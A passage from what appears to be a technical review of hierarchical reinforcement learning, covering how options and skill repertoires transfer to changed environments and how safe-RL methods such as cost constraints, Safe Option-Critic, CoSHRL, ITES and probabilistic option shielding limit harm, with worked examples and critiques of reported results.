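Cannon and Şimşek tested a deep-learning version on eight Procgen games. It learned two levels of 25 options each during 20 million steps on the first 100 stages of each game. They then reset the high-level policy, kept the options fixed, and trained for another 5 million steps. During this phase, they tested the agent on stages from the training range (in-distribution) and on later stages it had never encountered (out-of-distribution).

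Cannon and Şimşek compared FraCOs with PPO, phasic policy gradient (a variant of PPO that alternates between two phases of training), and a version of option-critic trained with PPO. Averaged over the eight games, with eight runs per game, FraCOs scored higher than all three on both kinds of stages, whether or not the agent kept the network layers that process the image. They consider the version that kept these layers the fair comparison with option-critic, whose options depend on them.

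The result shows that short options from one set of stages can help on others. The dynamics stayed the same throughout, so the tests don't show how well the options work when the dynamics change. Each sequence in these tests has only three actions, so even an option made of options lasts at most nine primitive steps. An option doesn't react to the state during a sequence of primitive actions, so much longer options of this kind would probably work less well on a slippery floor.

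### Selecting from a repertoire

An agent can prepare many different behaviours in advance and, after a change, look for one that still works instead of learning a new one. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014) applies this idea to a six-legged robot. It describes each gait by the share of time that each leg touches the ground, with five possible values per leg, which gives 15,625 combinations. A single search, run in simulation with an undamaged robot, looked for the fastest gait for each combination and found about 13,000 gaits.

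When the robot detects that it has slowed down, it tries a gait that should be fast according to the simulation. It measures the actual speed and updates its predictions for that gait and similar ones. If a gait that relies on the middle left leg fails, the predicted speeds of other gaits that rely on this leg also fall. When it picks the next gait, the robot balances trying gaits that are predicted to be fast against trying gaits whose speed is uncertain. It stops once a tested gait's speed exceeds 90% of the highest remaining predicted speed.

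| Condition | Standard gait (m/s) | Selected gait, median (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |

After damage, the robot needed a median of eight trials and 66 seconds to recover. This comes from 40 experiments per condition on the physical robot, using eight separately generated repertoires. A robotic arm with 14 kinds of joint damage usually recovered in under 30 seconds. When Cully and colleagues ran the same kind of search directly over the gait's 36 parameters, without the repertoire, it found no working gait.

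This is strong evidence that a robot can survive a large change in its dynamics without training for it. However, the standard gait is a weak comparison because an engineer designed it for six working legs. The robot must also be able to survive several bad trials, and on a narrow bridge it may not get a second attempt after a stumble.

#### Varied solutions to a single task

Kumar, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *One Solution is Not All You Need*, build a much smaller repertoire with reinforcement learning. They train several policies in one environment, each selected by a latent code $z$. As in other methods for discovering diverse skills, a second network $q$ tries to identify the code from the states that the agent visits. The reward is

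$$r(s,a) + \alpha\, \mathbb{1}\big[R(\pi_z) \ge R^* - \varepsilon\big]\,\big(\log q(z \mid s) - \log p(z)\big)$$

where $R^*$ is the best return, estimated by first training an ordinary agent. A policy earns the bonus for being different only if its return is within $\varepsilon$ of $R^*$. The agent thus learns several good routes through a forest, but gets no bonus for walking in circles. In a changed environment, it runs each policy for one episode and keeps the one with the highest return.

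According to the theory, such a repertoire should survive a change if the best policy for the changed environment has a return within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in the original one and produces the same paths in both. A tree across the shortest route meets these conditions if a slightly longer route is still open. A slippery floor doesn't, because it alters the paths of every policy. A broken motor meets them only if some good policy doesn't use that motor. Kumar and colleagues tested obstacles, forces on a joint and failed motors, and report that their method outperformed standard and robust learning methods.

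Trying each policy for one episode is a noisy test if the outcome depends on chance. For example, on the worse floor, the corridor succeeds 36% of the time and the detour succeeds 60% of the time. An agent that tries each once and breaks ties at random picks the detour only 62% of the time.

### The same skills under six language models

How well skills are chosen also depends on the model choosing them. Wang, Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Drives Reuse*, show this with UniCraft, a library of robot skills. The skills are Python programs, such as one that picks up an object, rather than options learned by reinforcement learning. The language model GPT-6 Astra wrote and revised them over 2,700 practice runs with six simulated robots. Wang and colleagues then froze the library and its written instructions and gave them to five other language models, which decided when to use each skill.

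The table shows success rates in per cent on robots absent from the practice runs. The robosuite tests, which had the standard limit of 2,000 simulation steps, also used an unfamiliar set of tasks.

| Language model | robosuite (150 runs) | RoboTwin (50 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.7 | 74.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 67.3 | 66.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 48.0 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 32.7 | 34.0 |
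| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28.0 | 50.0 |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 24.7 | 26.0 |

With identical skills, success on robosuite ranged from about 25% to 67% across models. This corresponds to one half of the crossed comparison of levels. When Wang and colleagues doubled the step limit to 4,000, Astra's success rate rose to 83.3%, while MiniMax's stayed at 24.7%. MiniMax often reached its limit of 200 model requests before finishing.

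The experiment can't explain why the models differ. Some may be worse at controlling a robot with any library. Others may be capable but poorly suited to instructions Astra developed. Running each model without the library would help separate these explanations.

*Skill2Real* (He, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares Astra's performance with and without a frozen skill library that another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had developed in simulation. On unseen long tasks, skills for local actions such as grasping raised Astra's success rate from 2.0% to 35.3%, and adding programs that combine these skills raised it to 56.3%. On a physical robot arm, average task completion was 27.5% without the library, 56.3% with local skills and 78.8% with the full library.

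### Signs that the strategy should change

If task success changes greatly when a different high-level policy or language model chooses among the same skills, the designer should improve how skills are chosen before changing the skills themselves. Retraining the high-level policy is a reasonable first step. If each skill still reaches its subgoal but task success levels off below that of a well-trained flat policy, the skills probably lack a behaviour that the task requires, and further training of the high-level policy will not add it.

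If a skill's error is consistent, that favours correcting its outputs and leaving the skill itself unchanged. For example, if a gripper always stops three centimetres short, a fixed offset may be enough. If it stops short on one attempt and goes too far on the next, from what appears to be the same state, either the outcome is random or the sensors miss something important. A better sensor or a skill that can recover from errors is then more promising. If a correction overrides the skill's outputs most of the time, it has in effect become a new skill, and training one directly would be simpler.

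During fine-tuning, the designer should keep a copy of the old skills and also test the new versions in the old environment. If a new version succeeds less often there and the robot may have to return, the designer should add it as a separate skill and keep the old one.

A repertoire is no longer adequate when the best predicted performance among its untested behaviours falls below what the task requires. If the six-legged robot must walk at 0.20 metres per second and no untested gait is likely to exceed 0.15, more trials would only waste time and risk further damage. The robot then needs a repair or new gaits.

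## Safety constraints during the learning of options

A skill can complete its task every time and still cause damage in the process. For example, a delivery robot might make every delivery but scrape the same door frame on each trip. Fine-tuning it on the task reward won't stop the scraping unless the reward includes a penalty for the damage.

In a constrained MDP, the environment returns a cost as well as a reward at each step, and the agent maximises the reward while keeping the cost within a safety limit. Geibel and Wysotzki (2011), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*, use the example of a chemical plant that may explode to explain why the cost should be separate from the reward, which is the plant's yield. If the designer subtracts a large penalty from the reward for an explosion, the agent will usually avoid one, but the designer doesn't know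 how likely an explosion still is. With a separate cost of 1 for an explosion and 0 for everything else, the expected total cost equals the probability of an explosion, so the designer can limit that probability directly.

Let $C$ be the total cost of an episode. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways to write the constraint, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) adds limits on the CVaR. Four common forms are:

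| Form of limit | Condition |
|---|---|
| Average cost | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le K$ |
| Average cost in the worst cases | $\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le K$ |
| Chance of ever entering an unsafe state | $\Pr(\text{any unsafe state}) \le \xi$ |
| Cost of every episode | $\Pr(C \le K) = 1$ |

Suppose the limit $K$ is 10, and 95 episodes in 100 cost 4 while the other five cost 60. The average is 6.8, which is within the limit. But the worst tenth of episodes cost 32 on average, which violates the CVaR condition, and the five episodes that cost 60 violate the condition that every episode stay within the limit. Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, object to average limits because they allow dangerous behaviour in states the agent rarely visits. They instead limit the expected future cost in every state the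 agent can reach. *Saute RL* (2022) requires every episode to stay within the limit with probability 1, which is much stricter than limiting the average or the CVaR.

### Dividing an episode's limit among options

Options that each meet their own safety limit can together break the limit for the whole episode, because their expected costs add up. Suppose an agent runs three options, each with an expected cost of 4 and a limit of 5, and the limit for the episode is 10. Each option is within its limit, but the episode has an expected cost of 12. Chances of an accident combine in nearly the same way. If each option independently has a 4% chance of a collision, the chance of at least one collision is 11.5%.

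Dividing the limit equally would allow each option a cost of 3.33. All three options would then exceed their share, although reducing the cost of one from 4 to 2 would be enough to meet the overall limit. The designer would also need to know how many options an episode will contain. And an option's cost depends on where it starts, so a share that is large enough after one option may be too small after another.

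A more flexible approach is to carry the unspent part of the limit from one option to the next. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026), which concerns learning safely from recorded data, makes the remaining budget $b$ part of the state, as OC3 does. In the simplest version, the update after each step is

$$b' = \frac{b - c(s,a)}{\gamma}$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ adjusts for discounting, which makes later costs count for less. Without discounting, the agent subtracts each cost from what it has left. Suppose each of the three options costs either 1 or 7 with equal probability, which is still 4 on average. If the first option costs 1, the agent has 9 left, enough for the expected cost of the other two. If it costs 7, the agent has 3 left, which is less than the expected cost of another such option, so it must finish the task at a lower cost or stop.

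The high-level policy could also learn how to divide the budget. In *Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026), a planner chooses a subgoal and decides how much of its remaining budget to allocate to it. The planner's budget is a resource for solving the task, not a limit on harm.

In *Handling Long and Richly Constrained Tasks through Constrained Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Sinha and Varakantham (2023) explain why safety is harder to ensure when both levels learn by reinforcement. The high-level policy must set limits for the low-level policy that never add up to more than the total allowed, and the low-level policy must act well under any limit it might receive. In their view, existing methods could not meet either requirement.

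### Penalising unpredictable outcomes

Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, avoid the problem of dividing a limit because their method has neither a limit nor a separate cost. It extends option-critic by penalising options whose outcomes are hard to predict. The measure is the temporal-difference error $\delta$, which ROPI also uses to evaluate options. The "controllability" of option $o$ in state $s$ is

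$$\text{con}(s,o) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_o}\big[\delta^2(s,o,a)\big]$$

and the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,Q(s_0,o_0) + \psi\,\text{con}(s_0,o_0)\,\big]$$

where $s_0$ and $o_0$ are the first state and option of an episode. If the error is always either +5 or −5, the controllability is −25. With $\psi = 0.05$, the agent would then accept an expected return up to 1.25 lower to make the outcome fully predictable. (The printed formula for $\delta$ averages over the possible next states, which makes it zero whenever the values are correct. The algorithm uses the state that actually follows, so the unpredictability remains.)

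The penalty acts on the intra-option policies. The termination conditions are learned as in option-critic, and the high-level policy is still trained only to maximize return. The penalty also applies only to the start of each episode. In the gridworld below, episodes start in random cells, so the penalty eventually covers most of the grid. In a game that always starts the same way, it can affect later play only because the same network chooses all the actions. Jain and colleagues suggest extending the penalty to every state and option in the episode.

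They first tested the method in a four-room gridworld with a frozen patch on one of the routes to the goal. Cells in the patch gave a random reward between −15 and 15, with the same average of 0 as ordinary cells. In each of 200 runs, the agents learned four options over 600 episodes. Ordinary option-critic used both routes about equally, while the agents with $\psi = 0.05$ mostly avoided the patch, and their returns varied less. In CartPole, over 50 runs, $\psi = 0.25$ worked best, leading to faster learning and less variation.

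The Atari tests show how much depends on $\psi$. The table gives average scores over 100 games after training.

| $\psi$ | MsPacman | Amidar | Q\*Bert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary options) | 2,285 | 761 | 16,881 |
| 0.05 | 2,481 | 569 | 17,642 |
| 0.10 | 2,711 | 925 | 14,490 |
| 0.15 | 2,056 | 781 | 1,478 |
| 0.25 | 2,290 | 459 | 298 |

The best setting beats ordinary options in each game, by 19%, 22% and 5%. But this compares the best of four penalty settings with a single baseline, and the best setting differs between games. A poor setting can greatly reduce the score. With $\psi = 0.15$, the agent loses 91% of its score in Q\*Bert. The scores also don't measure safety. Even the variation between plays of the same game did not always fall. At $\psi = 0.10$, the standard deviation fell from 757 to 599 in MsPacman but rose slightly in Amidar, from 204 to 212.

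### Why low variance is not safety

Suppose option A always earns a reward of 10 and always knocks over a vase, while option B earns 5 or 15 with equal probability and never touches anything. If knocking over the vase doesn't affect the reward, both options earn 10 on average. Option A has a variance of 0 and option B a variance of 25, so a method that penalises variance chooses A. Subtracting a fixed amount for the vase would lower A's average reward, but the variance penalty would still favour A.

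Geibel and Wysotzki found the same problem in their own gridworld, where a policy that went to the dangerous states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that went to the goal as fast as possible. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) repeats the objection and defines risk by the unsafe states an agent may enter. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2020) constructs a case in which variance ranks policies in the wrong order. A policy exposed to a hidden source of arbitrarily large losses has a lower variance than one without it if the hidden noise is small enough.

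The frozen patch could not reveal this weakness because its only "unsafe" feature was that its rewards varied. If the patch had always given a reward of 0 but damaged the robot's wheels, the method would have treated it as ordinary floor.

Penalising variance makes more sense when unpredictability is itself the harm. Wachi and colleagues mention finance, where investors weigh expected profit against its variation. Penalising variance may also help when a designer has no list of unsafe states, because the agent can calculate the penalty from rewards alone, whereas a method that enforces a limit on harm needs a cost signal.

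### Searching for a route within the limit

Lu and colleagues leave the limit entirely to the upper level. In their method, CoSHRL, the low-level policy learns to move between nearby states by the shortest route and ignores cost when choosing actions. It also learns a probability distribution for the cost of each such move. An upper-level search then uses these estimates to choose waypoints between the start and a distant goal:

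1. The search samples a new point near the waypoints it already has.
2. For each nearby waypoint, it combines the cost distribution of the path so far with that of the new segment. It rejects the connection if the CVaR of the total exceeds $K$.
3. It keeps the allowed connection that gives the shortest path, and reroutes other waypoints through the new point if that is shorter and within the limit.
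4. After a fixed number of samples, it returns the best path found to the goal.

If three segments have a cost of 4 each and the limit is 10, the search accepts the first two and rejects the third. It then looks for another route, perhaps one with a longer last segment that has a cost of 2. If the robot's owner raises the limit to 12, the original third segment becomes acceptable. The agent needs no retraining because only the search uses the limit $K$, and the low-level policy and its cost estimates do not depend on it.

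Lu and colleagues tested this in a maze with two hazardous areas, where each step inside counted 1 towards a safety limit. With limits of 4, 7 and 10, the agent nearly always reached the goal and exceeded the limit in 4%, 6% and 6% of runs. Two flat methods with the same kind of limit almost never reached the goal. In a second maze, where the agent had only camera images, it succeeded in over 95% of runs and exceeded limits of 0, 4 and 8 in 2%, 4% and 5%.

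In a harder version of the first maze, each hazardous step had a random cost of 0, 1 or 2. The limit was always 10, but it applied to the average cost of the worst 90%, 50% or 10% of runs.

| Worst cases in the limit | Their average cost | Runs that cost more than 10 | Path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.5 | 16% | 47.8 |
| 50% | 9.2 | 11% | 48.6 |
| 10% | 12.1 | 7% | 48.6 |

The strictest version missed its limit by 21%, which Lu and colleagues attribute to the approximate way the agent represents cost distributions. Its paths in this maze were only 1.6% longer than the most lenient version's. SORB, a similar planner without a cost limit, exceeded a cost of 10 in 30.5% of runs.

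The search can make a larger error when it adds up the segments' costs, because it treats them as independent. Suppose each of three segments costs 1 nine times in ten and 11 otherwise. If the expensive cases are independent, the worst tenth of journeys cost 15.9 on average. If one slippery floor makes all three segments expensive together, the worst tenth cost 33. The search would accept this path under a limit of 20 in either case.

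CoSHRL's low-level policy also takes the shortest route between two waypoints even if a small detour would avoid a hazard. The search can avoid that hazard only by choosing different waypoints.

### Learning to set safe subgoals

*Imagine to Ensure Safety in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Gorbov, Latyshev and Panov, 2026) presents ITES, a method in which a high-level policy sets a subgoal every 10 or 20 steps and a low-level policy tries to reach it. ITES trains both policies to take cost into account. The agent also learns a cost model, which estimates the probability that a state is safe, and a world model, which predicts the next state.

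The high-level policy minimises

$$L = -Q(s,g) - \beta\,P_{\text{safe}}(g) + \lambda\,Q_c(s,g) + \text{a penalty for subgoals that are too far away}$$

where $g$ is the proposed subgoal, $Q$ its expected return and $P_{\text{safe}}$ the cost model's estimate. $Q_c$ is the expected cost from now until the end of the episode. Gorbov and colleagues added it because a subgoal may be safe in itself but lie behind an obstacle. The agent adjusts the weight $\lambda$ as in OC3, here by comparing $Q_c$ with the episode's limit.

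During the low-level policy's training, the agent uses the world model to predict the state a random number of steps ahead, and lowers the policy's score if the cost model rates that state as unsafe. This penalty is meant to prevent cases such as a robot accelerating dangerously on its way to a safe subgoal. Costs varied more when Gorbov and colleagues removed the penalty, and were substantially higher when they removed the high-level safety terms.

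The main tests used an ant robot in two mazes, where each step close to a wall incurred a cost of 1, and a robot arm that had to push an object around a hazardous area. The table gives averages over five training runs for ITES and for the flat method that succeeded most often in each task.

| Task | Cost limit | ITES success | ITES cost | Best flat success | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-shaped maze | 25 | 88% | 15.2 | 38% | 83.6 |
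| W-shaped maze | 200 | 35% | 183 | 5% | 154 |
| Pushing | 25 | 42% | 12.8 | 5% | 54.7 |

Some flat methods had even lower costs. In the C-shaped maze, CUP's cost was 6.8 and SafeDreamer's was 13, but neither ever reached the goal. Gorbov and colleagues explain that these agents hardly moved.

HRAC-LAG is a fairer comparison because it has the same hierarchy as ITES and a simpler cost penalty. In the C-shaped maze, it succeeded about as often as ITES, and so did the hierarchy without any safety penalty. The hierarchy therefore explains most of the advantage in success there. The two learned models matter more for cost, which was 42% lower with ITES than with HRAC-LAG.

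On three shorter navigation tasks with a cost limit of 40, ITES had average returns of 19.6, 18.3 and 8.6, with costs of 32.8, 21.7 and 33.5. FOCOPS, the best flat method that stayed within the limit, averaged returns of 15.0, 15.2 and 7.6.

#### How far the safety claim holds

In the published ITES algorithm, the cost model only influences training, by making subgoals it rates as unsafe less attractive. The algorithm doesn't check a subgoal before the robot pursues it, so if the high-level policy still proposes one that the cost model rates as unsafe, the low-level policy heads for it. Gorbov and colleagues nevertheless claim that ITES provides "verifiable subgoal safety".

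The ratings also depend on what the cost model has learned. After an initial 30,000 random steps, it detects only 20–30% of the hazardous states in the C-shaped maze. It needs about 500,000 steps to become reasonably accurate, and the robot must enter hazards during this time to learn where they are. Even with an accurate cost model, training can miss a brief danger because it improves the average safety of the predicted steps. If one of 19 steps is certain to be unsafe and the rest are safe, the average safety is still about 95%.

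Another weakness of the rule for $\lambda$ is that it compares the expected remaining cost with the whole episode's limit, ignoring the cost already incurred. With three options that cost 4 each and a limit of 10, the expected remaining cost (ignoring discounting) is 12 at the first decision, 8 at the second and 4 at the third. The updates therefore change $\lambda$ by +2, −2 and −6, so the penalty tends to shrink even though the episode exceeds its limit. Subtracting the incurred cost from the limit would leave 10, 6 and 2 for the comparison, and each update would be +2.

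The reported costs also don't fully support the claim that ITES met its limit consistently across training runs. The average cost in the C-shaped maze was 15.2 ± 17.3. If 17.3 is the standard deviation over the five runs, at least one run must have exceeded the limit of 25, because five costs between 0 and 25 with that average have a standard deviation of at most about 13.6.

ITES also needs a designer to specify, for each task, which parts of the state make up a subgoal, a limitation that Gorbov and colleagues acknowledge.

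### Comparing the designs under a changed environment

| | Safe Option-Critic | CoSHRL | ITES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where safety acts | Intra-option policies | Upper-level search | Both levels, during training |
| What it avoids | Unpredictable outcomes | Routes with an estimated cost above the limit | Subgoals and movements rated unsafe |
| Three options that cost 4 each, limit 10 | Accepts them if their outcomes are predictable | Rejects the third | Discourages them but may still run all three |
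| Reward given up in tests | From none to 98% of the score, depending on $\psi$ | 1.6% longer paths under the strictest limit | Little or no success in the C-shaped maze |

None of the three teams tested its agents in an environment that had changed since training. Lu and colleagues varied the start, the goal and the limit, but kept each map the same. This gap is serious because small increases in each option's cost can together break the limit for the episode. For example, three options with a cost of 3 each in training total 9, which is within a limit of 10, but if a more slippery floor raises each cost to 4, the total of 12 exceeds the limit.

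CoSHRL should be the easiest to update if a new hazard adds cost without affecting movement. The low-level policy can stay the same because it was trained without cost, so the agent only has to learn new cost estimates before searching again. Until it learns them, the search will not rule out routes through the hazard. A new wall would also require the low-level policy to learn new movements.

ITES would need more retraining because the old costs have shaped both of its policies. In the ant mazes, the robot observes its coordinates but not the walls, so in a new maze the cost model would still predict costs where the old walls stood and would miss the new ones. Transfer is more likely in the navigation tasks, where the robot has distance sensors that detect hazards. Safe Option-Critic has no cost estimates to update, and its penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid the new floor if the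 harm is predictable.

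## Accepting or rejecting options by their probability of staying safe

Training with safety penalties makes harmful choices less likely, but the trained policy can still make them. A shield blocks or down-weights unsafe choices before the agent carries them out. Most shields rate one primitive action at a time, but Ascari and colleagues extend the idea to whole options.

### Shields for single actions

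A shield needs a safety rating for each action. In probabilistic logic shielding (PLS), a method from 2023, a short program of rules provides it. Ascari and colleagues, who build on PLS, use a program that reads sensors for the four neighbouring cells and calculates the probability that an action is safe. Moving into a cell with a pedestrian is unsafe, and stopping is always safe. The sensor readings can be probabilities too, for example from a neural network that recognises pedestrians. The shield then multiplies the policy's probability for each action by the action's safety and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

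$$\pi^{+}(a\mid s)=\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\pi(a\mid s)}{\sum_{a'}P(\text{safe}\mid s,a')\,\pi(a'\mid s)}$$

Suppose that without the shield, the agent would go up 60% of the time, go left 30% and stop 10%. A pedestrian is probably standing in the cell above, so going up has a 20% chance of being safe, while the other two actions are certainly safe. With the shield, the agent goes up 23% of the time, left 58% and stops 19%.

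These ratings cover only the next step. A car may accelerate safely towards a green light and then be unable to stop when the light turns red. In the gridworld with inertia, moving up to the cell just below a pedestrian is safe in itself, but inertia may then carry the agent into the pedestrian.

A shield can look further ahead if it has a model of the dynamics. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot et al., 2026) tests how far ahead it needs to look. The shield estimates the transition probabilities from the agent's experience. It normally allows an action only if the agent could then stay safe for the next $h$ steps with a probability of at least 95%. In one task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one on which it may slip, then follows the chosen road for 100 steps. When $h$ was 75 or less, the agent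 took the risky road, and 40.1% of episodes were unsafe. When $h$ was 100 or more, it took the safe road, and no episodes were unsafe.

Looking further ahead can also greatly reduce reward. In a task where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, increasing $h$ from 6 to 200 lowered the share of unsafe episodes from 47.1% to 1.5%, but the average reward fell from 24.6 to 1.2.

### The safety of a whole option

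Ascari and colleagues call their method Probabilistic Option Shielding (POS). It leaves each option's policy unchanged and rates the option by the probability that it finishes without an unsafe step. If the option lasts $T$ steps, its safety is

$$P(\text{safe}\mid s,o)=\mathbb{E}\left[\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}P(\text{safe}\mid s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where the average covers all the paths the option may take from state $s$. Multiplying the steps assumes that, on any given path, the safety of one step is independent of the safety of the others. A camera that misreads the same shadow five times in a row violates this assumption. If there is a 10% chance that the shadow is a pedestrian, the option is 90% safe, but the product over five steps is 0.59.

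Listing every path would take too long, so Ascari and colleagues rewrite the definition as a recursion. With $f(s)$ as the option's safety from state $s$,

$$f(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\big(\beta_o(s')+(1-\beta_o(s'))\,f(s')\big)\Big]$$

If the option ends in the next state $s'$, its probability of staying safe is that of the current step. If it continues, the agent multiplies that probability by the probability that the remaining steps stay safe. Suppose the current step is safe with probability 0.98, the option then ends with probability 0.25, and otherwise the remaining steps stay safe with probability 0.80. The option's probability of staying safe is $0.98 \times (0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.80) \approx 0.83$.

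Without a further condition, the equation can have many solutions. For an option that waits in a safe cell and never ends, it reduces to $f(s) = f(s)$, so 0.2 and 1 are both solutions. Ascari and colleagues therefore assume that every option ends within $N$ steps. They prove that after $k$ applications of the equation, the estimates from two initial guesses differ by at most the guesses' original difference times the probability that the option is still running after $k$ steps. This probability is zero after $N$ applications, so every initial guess gives the same answer.

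This assumption excludes some ordinary options, such as the one in the corridor with walls, where the number of slips has no upper limit. The same inequality still implies a single answer, because the chance that the option is still running shrinks towards zero, but the guesses only approach that answer gradually. A designer could instead impose a time limit, but the state would then have to include the elapsed time, which partly determines when the option ends.

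A more practical limitation is that the score ignores what happens after the option ends. Suppose one option takes the agent down a ten-cell road and each step is 99% safe, so it scores 0.90. Another covers only two cells, and each step is 96% safe, so it scores 0.92. Despite the second option's higher score, an agent that uses it five times to cover the same road stays safe only 66% of the time. An option can also score 1 and end in a place where every continuation is dangerous.

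### Learning the scores

The agent can learn these scores without a model of the dynamics. It keeps an estimate $\hat P(s,o)$, called a safety critic, and after each step calculates the target

$$y=P(\text{safe}\mid s,a)\,\big[\beta_o(s')+(1-\beta_o(s'))\,\hat P(s',o)\big]$$

It then moves the estimate a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards $y$. Suppose the current estimate is 0.90, the step was 99% safe, and the option continues in a state with an estimate of 0.80. The target $y$ is 0.79, and with $\alpha = 0.1$ the new estimate is 0.89. The critic can be a table or a neural network.

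Finally, the agent applies the PLS formula to options, where $\Pi$ is the high-level policy:

$$\Pi^{+}(o\mid s)=\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid s,o)\,\Pi(o\mid s)}{\sum_{o'}P(\text{safe}\mid s,o')\,\Pi(o'\mid s)}$$

An option's safety depends on its own policy and the environment, but not on the high-level policy. The critic can therefore learn from data collected under any high-level policy, before or while the agent learns the task. It also remains valid when the goal changes but the environment stays the same, which is useful for reusable options.

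### Results in LogiCity

Ascari and colleagues tested POS in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a fixed goal. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal, violates a safety rule, or hits a step limit. Half of the episodes take place during school time, when pedestrians block the shortest route. The agent observes its coordinates and whether it is school time. The large map has 43 by 43 cells and a military zone that is always forbidden, so the safe route is a long detour. The stochastic map has 23 by 23 cells and the inertia described earlier. Ascari and colleagues supplied four options, each of which takes the agent to the next intersection in one compass direction.

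All methods used PPO and trained for 500,000 steps with ten seeds. Two of the five baselines chose single actions, one with PLS and one without. The other three used the same options as POS. Of these, one had no safety method, one subtracted a fixed penalty for each violation, and one used a Lagrangian penalty, whose weight adjusts to a cost limit. The table shows how many fewer violations POS had during training.

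| Baseline | Large map, critic learned online | Stochastic map, critic learned online | Stochastic map, pretrained critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options, no safety method | 87% | not reported | not reported |
| Options, Lagrangian penalty | 83% | 80% | 99% |
| Options, fixed penalty | baseline failed the task | 79% | 99% |
| Single actions with PLS | baseline failed the task | 75% | 98% |

With a pretrained critic, POS had almost no violations on the large map either. Both versions quickly learned an optimal policy on both maps.

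Many violations still remained on the large map. When Ascari and colleagues tuned the Lagrangian baseline, the setting they chose had 773 violations there and 77 on the stochastic map. If the main runs were similar, POS with an online critic had roughly 130 violations on the large map and 15 on the stochastic map. These totals cover all of training, so they measure the agent's safety while learning, not the safety of its final policy. The totals for the pretrained critic appear to exclude violations from the critic's own training, in which the agent has to encounter danger to learn which options lead to it.

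POS and the option baselines use the same options, so comparing them shows that the shield helps. But POS also has more information than the Lagrangian method. It uses rules and sensors to identify unsafe moves in advance, while the Lagrangian method learns from violations only after they happen. PLS has the same rules and sensors as POS but chooses single actions, so comparing it with POS changes two things at once. A further baseline could run the four options with a PLS check at every step and interrupt an option when its next move is unsafe.

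POS also relies on designer-supplied options, correct safety rules and noise-free sensors. On the large map, movement is deterministic, so as long as the pedestrians stay in place, an option's true safety is either 0 or 1, and reweighting has the same effect as blocking the unsafe options. Only the stochastic map tests intermediate scores. There, inertia repeats the agent's previous move, but the critic receives only the coordinates and the school-time signal, not that move. An agent that has just moved up is more likely to hit a pedestrian above it than one that arrived from the side, yet the critic gives both the same score. This score is an average over the ways the agent usually arrives, so it does depend on the high-level policy.

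### Reweighting and thresholds

Reweighting rarely excludes an option. If two options are equally likely under the high-level policy and have scores of 0.90 and 0.80, the agent picks them 53% and 47% of the time. This raises the chance of a safe choice only from 85.0% to 85.3%. If the scores are 0.10 and 0.05, the agent picks the first option 67% of the time and the second 33%, although both are very dangerous. Reweighting is certain to exclude an option only if its score is exactly 0, and if all options score 0, the formula divides by zero.

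The high-level policy can also learn to avoid an option with a low score because a violation ends the episode without a reward. But it learns this from the task reward, so it may still choose a dangerous option that usually reaches the goal quickly.

With a threshold of 0.85, the agent accepts the option that scores 0.90 and rejects the one that scores 0.80. The designer has to decide what happens when no option passes. In that case, Brorholt and colleagues let the agent choose among actions whose probability of staying safe is within one percentage point of the safest action's. In their aircraft task, where the agent has to keep its distance from another plane, the shield used this fallback most of the time. The final policies were unsafe in 8.3% of episodes, even though the threshold allowed a risk of only 5%.

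Another possibility is to hand control to a recovery policy trained to minimise violations. Zhou and colleagues do this for single actions when a safety critic predicts too high a cost, and they point out that the task policy and the recovery policy can be seen as two options. The agent could also stop and wait for help. None of the four LogiCity options is designed to do this, but stopping could be added as a one-step option. Stopping is always safe under the LogiCity rules, so this option would always pass the threshold, and an agent without a strong reason to move might never leave its cell. Stopping a real car on a motorway can be dangerous, so the option would need its own safety estimate there.

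A threshold for each choice does not limit the risk of the whole episode, because the risks of successive options accumulate. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) solves this problem for single actions with a violation budget, the highest probability of a later violation that the agent is still allowed. Suppose the budget is 0.10 and an action leads to a narrow bridge with probability 0.1 and to open ground otherwise. Even the best policy has a 50% chance of a later violation from the bridge and a 5% chance from open ground. The action needs a budget of $0.1 \times 0.50 + 0.9 \times 0.05 = 0.095$, so the shield allows it. The agent then continues with a budget of at least 0.50 if it reaches the bridge and at least 0.05 if it reaches open ground.

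### Scores that are out of date

Safety scores can become outdated, as the option values did in the corridor example. Suppose each step of a ten-step option is 99% safe, giving the option a score of 0.90. If a more slippery floor makes each step only 95% safe, the option's true safety falls to 0.60, but a critic that no longer learns still ranks it above an alternative whose safety is 0.80 on either floor.

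The table shows how often the agent's next choice is safe if the high-level policy rates both options equally. The threshold is 0.85, and if no option passes it, the agent takes the safest one.

| Rule | Old floor | New floor, old scores | New floor, correct scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | 85% | 69% | 71% |
| Threshold | 90% | 60% | 80% |

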